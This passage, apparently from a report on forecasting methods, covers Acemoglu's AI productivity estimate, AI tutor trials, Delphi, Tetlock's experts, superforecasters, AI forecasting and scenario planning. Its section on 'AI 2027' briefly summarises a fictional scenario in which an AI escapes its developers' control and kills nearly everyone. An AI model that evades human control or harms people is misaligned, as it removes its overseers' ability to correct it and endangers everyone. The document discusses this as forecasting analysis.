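Acemoglu took each input from other people's research. A study of what language models can do implied that 19.9 percent of the economy's tasks were exposed to AI. A study of computer vision found that companies could profitably automate about 23 percent of the exposed work. Multiplying the two gives 4.6 percent of tasks affected within ten years. He put the saving in labour costs on those tasks at 27 percent, the average from two experiments. In one, ChatGPT cut the time people needed for writing by 40 percent, and in the other, an AI assistant raised the output of customer-service staff by 14 percent. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the total saving is about 14.4 percent.

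Multiplying 0.046 by 0.144 gives a gain of 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. An earlier draft used a slightly larger saving and reached 0.71 percent. Acemoglu lowered the 0.66 percent estimate to 0.53 percent because, he argued, the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

The arithmetic is right apart from a small slip in the averaging. A 14 percent rise in output per hour cuts the time per customer by 12 percent, not 14. Correcting this lowers the final figure only to about 0.64 percent. The choice of inputs affects the result far more. In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published figures into the same formula and got results from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a middle estimate of 0.68. The table compares Acemoglu's inputs with a set that produces the top of their range.

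| Input | Acemoglu | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 68% |
| Share of those that companies can profitably automate in ten years | 23% | 80% |
| Labour saved on each task | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the cost | about 53% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 12.4% |

Replacing either of Acemoglu's first two inputs alone with the higher figure would raise his estimate to about 2.3 percent. Using both higher labour figures would raise it only to about 1.0 percent. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how many tasks AI will affect.

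The 23 percent looks like the weakest of Acemoglu's figures. It comes from a study of computer vision, where a bakery would have had to pay for a custom system to inspect its dough by camera. Language models need much less adapting, and one subscription covers many tasks. The experiments on labour saving also used the chatbots of 2020 to 2023, long before agents could finish a day's work on software. Both points suggest his estimate is too low. On the other hand, exposed tasks are only those where AI could help in principle, and Danish workers who used chatbots in 2023 and 2024 saw practically no change in earnings or hours.

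### Estimates outside the formula

Hulten's formula works for small changes to existing tasks. It leaves out new products, reorganised companies and faster scientific discovery. Acemoglu acknowledged that AI might transform science but did not expect much effect within ten years. AI's recent results in mathematics make this expectation seem less reliable, although proving a theorem adds little to economic output by itself.

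Much higher forecasts come from models in which AI can do every job people do. In a standard growth model, output depends on capital and labour, and doubling both doubles output. Companies can build more machines but not more workers, so each extra machine adds less than the last. If AI could do any job, companies could buy more labour as well as more capital, and the extra output would pay for another round of expansion. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed such models in 2023 and thought growth of 30 percent a year was plausible if AI could replace most human labour, but objections such as regulation and scarce materials kept them from being confident.

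How far AI could raise output depends mainly on whether some essential work will still need people. Suppose that tasks taking up a tenth of today's working hours must remain human, and that all other work is useless without them. Output could then grow enormously, but no more than tenfold, even if everyone moved into those tasks and however cheap the machines became. Acemoglu's data can't show whether such a limit exists, because he measured what AI could do to only a small part of today's work.

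Nobody has measured the accuracy of economic models of this kind as Farmer and Lafond did for cost trends. Acemoglu's ten-year forecast runs until 2034, and he has no other comparable forecast that has come due.

### What productivity figures can show by 2026

*Productivity and Costs* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) reports that American output per hour, outside farming, grew by 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3 percent a year, up from 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019 and close to the average of 2.2 percent since 1947.

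AI may account for part of the improvement, but about three of these years came before ChatGPT's release, and the pandemic disrupted both output and hours. Output per hour also rises when companies buy more equipment, so it isn't the same as the total-factor productivity that Acemoglu forecast. If companies are still reorganising around AI, as the J-curve suggests, the official figures may understate the gain.

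Even the past year's figure is uncertain. The bureau's first estimate, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 0.3 percentage points lower than the one it published about a month later. That revision is more than four times the yearly effect Acemoglu predicted.

Suppose that productivity growth normally varies by about 1.3 percentage points from year to year, and that the years are independent. To distinguish a lasting rise of 1.24 points from chance, economists would need four or five years of data. For a rise of 0.066 points, they would need about 1,500 years of data. They could therefore use national statistics to show before 2034 that the highest of Aghion and Bunel's estimates is wrong, but never to confirm Acemoglu's. To test his estimate, they would have to check its inputs by finding out how many tasks companies have handed to AI and how much they save on each.

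## Methods that use judgement: questions, panels, tournaments and scenarios

People who forecast what a technology will do to schools or families have to rely on judgement, because nobody has a cost curve for such effects. Since the 1950s, researchers have developed ways to make these judgements easier to check and combine.

### From a slogan to five questions

Forecasters can't score the prediction that AI tutors will transform schooling, because people can disagree about what counts as transformed. They can make it checkable by asking separately whether schools will have the tutors, whether students will use them, whether test scores will rise, who will gain most and how schools will respond. The table gives invented examples of such questions for public middle schools in the United States.

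| Subject | Question | Evidence that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Will at least 80 percent of schools offer an AI tutor by June 2029? | A national survey of head teachers |
| Use | In the 2028–29 school year, will the median student with access message the tutor on at least half of the days they practise? | Message records from the three largest suppliers |
| Test scores | Will the median effect in trials published from 2027 to 2029 exceed 0.15 standard deviations? | Randomised trials of a school year or longer, using tests that students sit without AI |
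| Who gains | In most of those trials, will students who started below average gain more than the others? | The same trials |
| Schools' response | By June 2030, will at least 10 percent of schools have cut the hours teachers spend on mathematics lessons? | The same national survey |

The forecaster also has to define an AI tutor, choose a second source in case the survey stops, and name someone to settle disputes.

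Researchers measure effects on test scores in standard deviations (SD), which reflect how widely students' scores vary. A gain of 0.26 SD would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

Three randomised trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 gave very different results. In Sierra Leone, researchers tested Google's Gemini tutor in 48 mathematics classrooms, half of which used it in two lessons a week for eight weeks. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) reports a gain of 0.26 standard deviations (SD), with a 95 percent interval from 0.03 to 0.49. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes a two-year trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor that works alongside Khan Academy's practice problems, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Scores rose by only 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year. At the University of Maryland, Liu, Sweet and colleagues compared sections of the same course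 and found that giving classes a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*).

The trials also differed greatly in how much students used the tutor. In Sierra Leone, teachers built it into lessons, and 69 percent of students used it for the full 12 hours requested. The researchers had expected far less, because voluntary use of new educational tools often stays around 5 percent. In Tennessee, 96 percent of students tried Khanmigo, but a typical student wrote to it on only about one practice day in three. Students mostly sent one- or two-word answers or clicked suggested prompts. A Stanford research centre studied another AI tutoring programme, in which students were supposed to complete two half-hour sessions a week. They averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, according to LA School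 Report.

*AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026) pointed out that only about 15 percent of the Maryland students with access ever opened the tutor. If the whole effect had come from those students, each would have lost about 2.5 SD (0.37/0.15), which is hard to believe. With only 30 instructors in the trial, chance differences between them are a more likely explanation. In a larger trial, reported in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), instructors designed their own AI tools, and scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 SD.

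Oreopoulos and Low say the Tennessee gains were similar to those from Khan Academy without an AI tutor, though that comparison relies on other studies, and that trials of earlier mathematics software generally found gains of 0.05 to 0.20 standard deviations. A tutor's ability to teach may no longer be the main limit on how much students learn. In *StudentBench* (2026), students preparing for the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school, learned about as much from AI tutors as from human ones. But those students, unlike most schoolchildren, had signed up to be tutored.

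Stronger students gained more in Sierra Leone. The estimates imply that a student who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 standard deviations, while one who started one standard deviation below average gained 0.06.

On this evidence, a forecaster might start with a probability of 80 percent for availability, since Khanmigo costs about $15 per student a year, and 15 percent for use. For test scores, 30 percent seems reasonable because 0.15 SD is in the upper part of the range for older software, as does 25 percent for weaker students gaining more. The trials provide little evidence on the last question, but schools rarely cut teaching hours quickly, so 5 percent might be reasonable. Someone who believes the slogan may disagree, and can then explain which number is too low.

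### Delphi

A forecaster can also ask several experts. In a meeting, however, people tend to defer to whoever is senior or speaks most confidently. At RAND in the 1950s, Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and Nicholas Rescher developed the Delphi method to avoid this:

1. A coordinator sends each expert the same questions.
2. The experts answer separately, with reasons.
3. The coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons, without names. Experts with extreme answers usually have to defend them.
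4. The experts revise their answers, and the coordinator repeats the process until the answers stop changing much.
5. The coordinator reports the final median and how much disagreement remains.

In the first study, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American arms production. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 and their final ones from 167 to 360.

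Experts can agree on a forecast and still be wrong. Suppose three experts expect an invention in 10, 20 and 60 years, and it actually takes 40. If they all settle on the median of 20, they agree but are off by 20 years. If instead the third expert makes a good argument and the other two move to 25 and 35 years, the new median of 35 is off by only five. Delphi therefore helps only when the people who change their minds are mostly those who were wrong.

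In experiments, the Delphi method seems to improve accuracy fairly often. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two. They were also more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one. But many of these experiments used students, who answered questions whose answers were already known or soon would be. The evidence is much less encouraging for forecasts that look decades ahead. Most of the unsuccessful expert forecasts in Mullins's study came from RAND's 1964 report, which was a Delphi exercise.

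### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades recording the forecasts of 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. He asked them multiple-choice questions, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he reported that the average expert did little better than random guessing and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Specialists were hardly more accurate than well-informed readers from other fields.

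How the experts thought mattered more than their qualifications. Tetlock used the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's terms, calling experts who explain most things with one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who combine many small ideas "foxes". Foxes were better calibrated, and the gap was widest when hedgehogs answered longer-range questions in their own field.

Muehlhauser, writing for Open Philanthropy, found that this study falls short of proving that nobody can forecast more than five years ahead, although people often cite it as proof. Tetlock asked for forecasts up to 25 years ahead, but only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due by 2005. His "long-term" results mostly cover three to five years, and accuracy fell less over that period than Muehlhauser had assumed.

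Tetlock and his colleagues published results for the longer forecasts in 2023. The forecasts were made in 1988 and 1997, for up to 25 years ahead, and covered which countries have nuclear weapons and where national borders lie, both of which change slowly. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time for borders. Expertise can therefore help over decades, at least with slow changes that have few possible outcomes. The social effects of a new technology are usually neither slow nor limited to a few outcomes.

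### Superforecasters

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, ran a forecasting tournament with about 500 questions on world events. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. The project put the most accurate 2 percent into teams and called them superforecasters. Most of them stayed near the top the following year, so luck alone can't explain their results. They tended to start from base rates, revise often in small steps and use finely graded probabilities. About an hour's training in such habits made ordinary volunteers more accurate too.

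The project also improved on the plain average of its forecasts by pushing it away from 50 percent. If p is the average, the adjusted forecast is

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

where a is greater than 1. With a = 2, an average of 70 percent becomes about 84 percent. The reason is that each forecaster knows only part of the evidence and cautiously stays near the middle. If many of them lean the same way for different reasons, the combined evidence is stronger than any one of them realises. If they have all read the same newspaper, the adjustment makes the forecast overconfident.

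Most of the tournament's questions closed within one to six months.

### Forecasts of catastrophe and of AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, put 172 questions to 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament covered threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. Participants forecast alone, then debated in teams and revised their answers. Answers to questions about distant dates such as 2100 would come too late to reward accuracy, so on those questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other skilled forecasters would answer.

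By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had known outcomes. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. On the AI progress questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent and experts gave them 24.6 percent, according to Longterm Wiki's summary. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that score in July 2025.

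Starting from base rates may have made the superforecasters less accurate on the AI questions, because little in the record before 2022 suggested such rapid progress. But these questions were few and closely related, so one surprise could make several forecasts wrong at once.

The two groups also disagreed about the distant future. The median expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Months of debate barely narrowed the gap. Accuracy on the resolved questions did not show which group was right, because the more accurate participants were not clearly more or less worried than the others.

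In 2025 the institute started a three-year panel of 339 experts, who answer new questions about AI roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Spread evenly over 15 years, a 60 percent chance is 4 percent a year. One early success can't show that the panel is badly calibrated, but the error is in the same direction as in the earlier tournament.

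The panel also forecasts social effects. Its experts expect that by 2030 people will use AI in 18 percent of American working hours, up from 4.1 percent when they answered, and that 15 percent of adults will use AI companions, according to Aigazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*. Earlier futurists rarely made such forecasts precisely enough to be checked. The outcomes will show whether experts who underestimate what AI can do also underestimate how much people use it.

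Good forecasting questions are hard to write. The institute gave panellists three descriptions of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each as the closest match to what had happened. It first reported that experts gave the rapid description a 23 percent chance. But an expert who was certain of moderate progress might also have answered 23 percent, if they expected some colleagues to judge it rapid. After readers pointed this out, the institute corrected its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

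### AI systems as forecasters

Several research groups announced in 2024 that language models could forecast nearly as well as superforecasters. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, describe flaws in the tests behind these claims. Some tests had too few questions. Some asked about events that happened before the model's training ended, so it could have learned the answers. Others let the model search the web, where it could find articles written after the event.

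A fair test uses questions about events that have not happened yet. In the summer of 2024, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 (lower is better) on one such test, ForecastBench. The best model scored 0.122, about the same as the median forecast of the general public.

The forecasting website Metaculus compares a team of the best AI systems with a team of about ten professional forecasters. The score for each question is 100 times the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the professionals led by about 11 points per question in the third quarter of 2024 and 20 in the second quarter of 2025. A lead of 20 points means that the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 1.22 times the probability that the AI team did.

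By 2026 AI systems had nearly caught up with professional forecasters. On questions from May to August, the professionals led by only 0.26 points, a statistical tie, as Ben Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026). In September AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). AI can also answer thousands of questions for little money, which no human panel could do.

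### From months to decades

Success on questions that close within months is weak evidence that a forecaster, human or machine, can predict decades ahead. Most things stay the same over three months, so a forecaster can do well by following the news and expecting little change.

Suppose the true chance of some lasting change, such as the closure of a school system's last printed-textbook office, is 1.5 percent every three months. One forecaster knows this, while another thinks it is 0.5 percent. On a three-month question, the second forecaster's expected Brier score is worse by 0.0001 (0.01²), too small a difference for any tournament to detect. On a 20-year question, which covers 80 such periods, the first would put the chance of the change at 70 percent (1 − 0.985⁸⁰) and the second at 33 percent. Their expected scores would differ by about 0.14.

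Long-range forecasts also depend on inventions nobody has made and on how people will react to them. Short questions test these abilities very little.

AI might eventually let researchers test long-range forecasting without waiting decades for the results. They could train a model only on texts written before, say, 1950, ask it about the following decades and score its answers immediately. They would have to keep all later knowledge out of both the texts and the questions, because even asking the model about the internet would reveal that something of that name was coming.

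### Preparing for several futures

Scenario planners aim for better decisions rather than accurate forecasts. A typical exercise starts with a decision, such as whether to build a refinery. The planners list what could affect it and separate what is already settled, such as the number of people who will reach working age, from what is uncertain. They often pick the two most important uncertainties, take two possible outcomes for each, and write a story about each of the four combinations. Then they check how each option would do in each story, and choose early signs that would show which story is coming true.

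The best-known success of scenario planning is Shell's. In the early 1970s, a team led by Pierre Wack showed the oil company's managers scenarios in which oil-producing countries restricted supply and prices jumped. Prices quadrupled after the embargo of October 1973, and Shell is said to have adapted faster than its rivals. But this account comes largely from people involved in the work, and companies have less reason to write about scenarios that did not help them.

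Experiments give modest support for scenario planning. Paul Schoemaker found in 1993 that management students usually gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working through scenarios. That is an improvement for people whose ranges are too narrow, as the energy experts' were. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found in a 2013 experiment that scenario planning made the wording of a choice less likely to change students' decisions. Neither study shows that organisations that plan this way do better over the years. That would be difficult to show, because companies that can afford a planning department differ from others in many ways.

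Technology assessment serves governments in a similar way. Its practitioners study what a technology might do, who might gain or lose, and what laws could change the outcome. The United States Congress created an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995. The office usually set out several policy options without recommending one. From the late 1980s, a public board in Denmark held conferences where about 15 ordinary citizens questioned experts and wrote their own conclusions. Citizens can raise concerns that engineers would not think of, such as a technology's effects on family life.

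It is hard to tell how much this work improved laws. Supporters of the American office, which cost about $20 million a year, credited its advice on one purchase of government computers with saving $368 million. But nobody knows what Congress would have done without the advice, and legislators can ask for a report and then ignore it. Timing is also difficult, because an early assessment faces Collingridge's problem that nobody yet knows what the harm will be, while one published too late is of little use.

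### Does a scenario raise belief in itself?

Imagining an event in detail tends to make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then gave the candidate it had imagined winning a better chance than the other group did. In a 1982 study of a new technology, Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter visited homes in Arizona that were about to get cable television. They told some residents about its advantages and asked others to imagine enjoying them. Later, 47 percent of those who had imagined the advantages subscribed, compared with 20 percent of the others.

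This effect, which is related to the conjunction fallacy (added detail makes a story seem more likely), also affects professionals. Tetlock asked experts to think through detailed scenarios for Canada's future, including Quebec's possible secession, and to judge how likely they were. The probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100 percent. Foxes, who had been the better forecasters, were affected most, perhaps because they could imagine more ways for each scenario to come true.

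A planner can reduce the problem by writing several scenarios and giving them probabilities that add up to 100 percent. In experiments by Edward Hirt and Keith Markman, people who had explained why one outcome might happen became less biased towards it after explaining a different one. But readers of a famous scenario usually don't see any alternatives to it.

### The case of "AI 2027"

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the next few years. In the story, a fictional American company automates its programming with AI early in 2027 and uses the AI to speed up its research. By the end of the year it has systems far more capable than people. In one ending the company keeps racing against China and the AI kills nearly everyone, while in the other the company slows down and keeps control of the AI. Many people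 read the story, and US Vice President J. D. Vance said he had.

AI 2027 does not present 2027 as certain. When it was published, Kokotajlo's median estimate was 2028, and some of his co-authors expected the main events later still. A reader could easily miss this, because the title contains a single year and the story gives no probabilities for its main events. The probabilities are in separate technical supplements.

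One of their models shows how a date can depend on a single assumption. It started from METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks AI can complete, and gave much of its weight to the possibility that each doubling would take 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 years

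On this assumption, within five years AI could finish tasks of any length, however short the tasks it can do today. A critic writing as titotal pointed this out in June 2025 and argued that past data did not support such a curve over simpler ones. The authors accepted some of the criticisms and corrected parts of the model, but defended the idea that doubling times shrink, arguing that an AI that can reliably do a month-long project may need few new skills to do a year-long one.

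At the end of 2025 the authors published a new model that put the full automation of programming about three years later than their earlier model had. Early in 2026 they graded their predictions for 2025 and concluded that progress had been roughly 65 percent as fast as predicted. They then moved their dates earlier as programming agents improved quickly during 2026.

Good forecasters change their forecasts in response to evidence, though some critics treated the first revision as an admission of failure. The scenario was specific enough for its authors to grade, unlike most futurists' forecasts, but nobody can yet grade its central events, which fall in 2027 and later. Nobody seems to have measured readers' beliefs before and after they read it. The experiments on imagination suggest that it made its version of events seem more likely, and many who remember the story will probably never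 hear about the revisions.

### What scorable questions leave out

The main objection to tournaments and panels is that scorable questions may leave out the effects that matter most. In 1900, the organisers of a tournament could have asked how many cars Americans would register by 1920. They would probably not have asked how cars would change courtship, and judges could not have agreed on an answer. Organisers choose questions that have official statistics, a deadline and a short list of outcomes, and many important social effects have none of these.

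The five questions about AI tutors have the same weakness. In one of the first randomised trials of AI in real classrooms, students felt less motivated when their teachers had an AI assistant, according to FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*. The damage was greatest among students whose teachers were already weak. None of the five questions covers motivation or teachers' use of AI, so a forecaster could get all five right and miss this effect.

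Forecasters can make some vague effects checkable by agreeing on who will judge them. For example, they might predict in 2026 that three named historians will conclude in 2040 that AI tutors changed childhood more than television did. Muehlhauser notes that using human judges can make almost any forecast precise enough to score, but is often too expensive. It also adds uncertainty, because forecasters have to predict the judges' verdict as well as the event.

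Early indicators are another partial answer. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance that AI tutors will have replaced much of classroom teaching by 2045. If that is going to happen, she thinks there is an 80 percent chance that most students with an AI tutor will be choosing to use it every week in 2029. If it isn't, she puts that chance at 30 percent. The overall chance of seeing the indicator is 45 percent (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3). If it appears, she should raise her forecast to 53 percent (0.24/0.45), and if it doesn't, she should lower it to 11 percent (0.06/0.55). She will learn something in three years, but only if she is right about how the indicator relates to the outcome.

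Good indicators are hard to find. In a study published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about the danger from AI. The concerned participants put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds most. The answer to one of the best questions was expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point. The two sides seem to have disagreed mostly about what will happen after 2030, or about how to interpret what happens before then.

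Conditional questions can make forecasts more useful to decision-makers. Sarma and colleagues, who reviewed methods of forecasting general AI, point out that knowing an event has a 20 percent chance of happening does little to help officials judge whether a particular policy would change that chance. A school district would learn more from two forecasts of its 2029 test scores, one assuming it schedules AI tutoring during lessons and the other assuming it only gives students access. If forecasters expect a gain of 0.15 standard deviations from scheduled tutoring and 0.05 from access alone, the district has a reason to schedule the tutoring.

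The difference between two such forecasts may not be an effect of the policy. Districts that schedule the lessons may also have better teachers, and forecasters will rightly take that into account. An organiser can avoid this by asking what would happen if a lottery decided which districts scheduled the lessons, and can score the forecasts if someone runs the lottery. Conditional questions also give forecasters less reason to be careful when nobody is likely to adopt the policy, because those forecasts will probably never be scored.

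Sarma and colleagues want planners to combine scenarios with early indicators. The indicators they suggest include long software projects and the point at which AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. They also warn that yearly reviews may be too slow if AI develops quickly.

Scenarios and scored questions can correct each other's faults. A story about a typical school day in 2035 might lead someone to ask who notices when a child is unhappy, a question unlikely to occur to someone reading official statistics. They can then look for something measurable to forecast, such as how often teachers refer students to counsellors in schools with and without AI tutors. Referrals are a poor measure of unhappiness, but a forecast of them could still reveal a change that test scores would miss.
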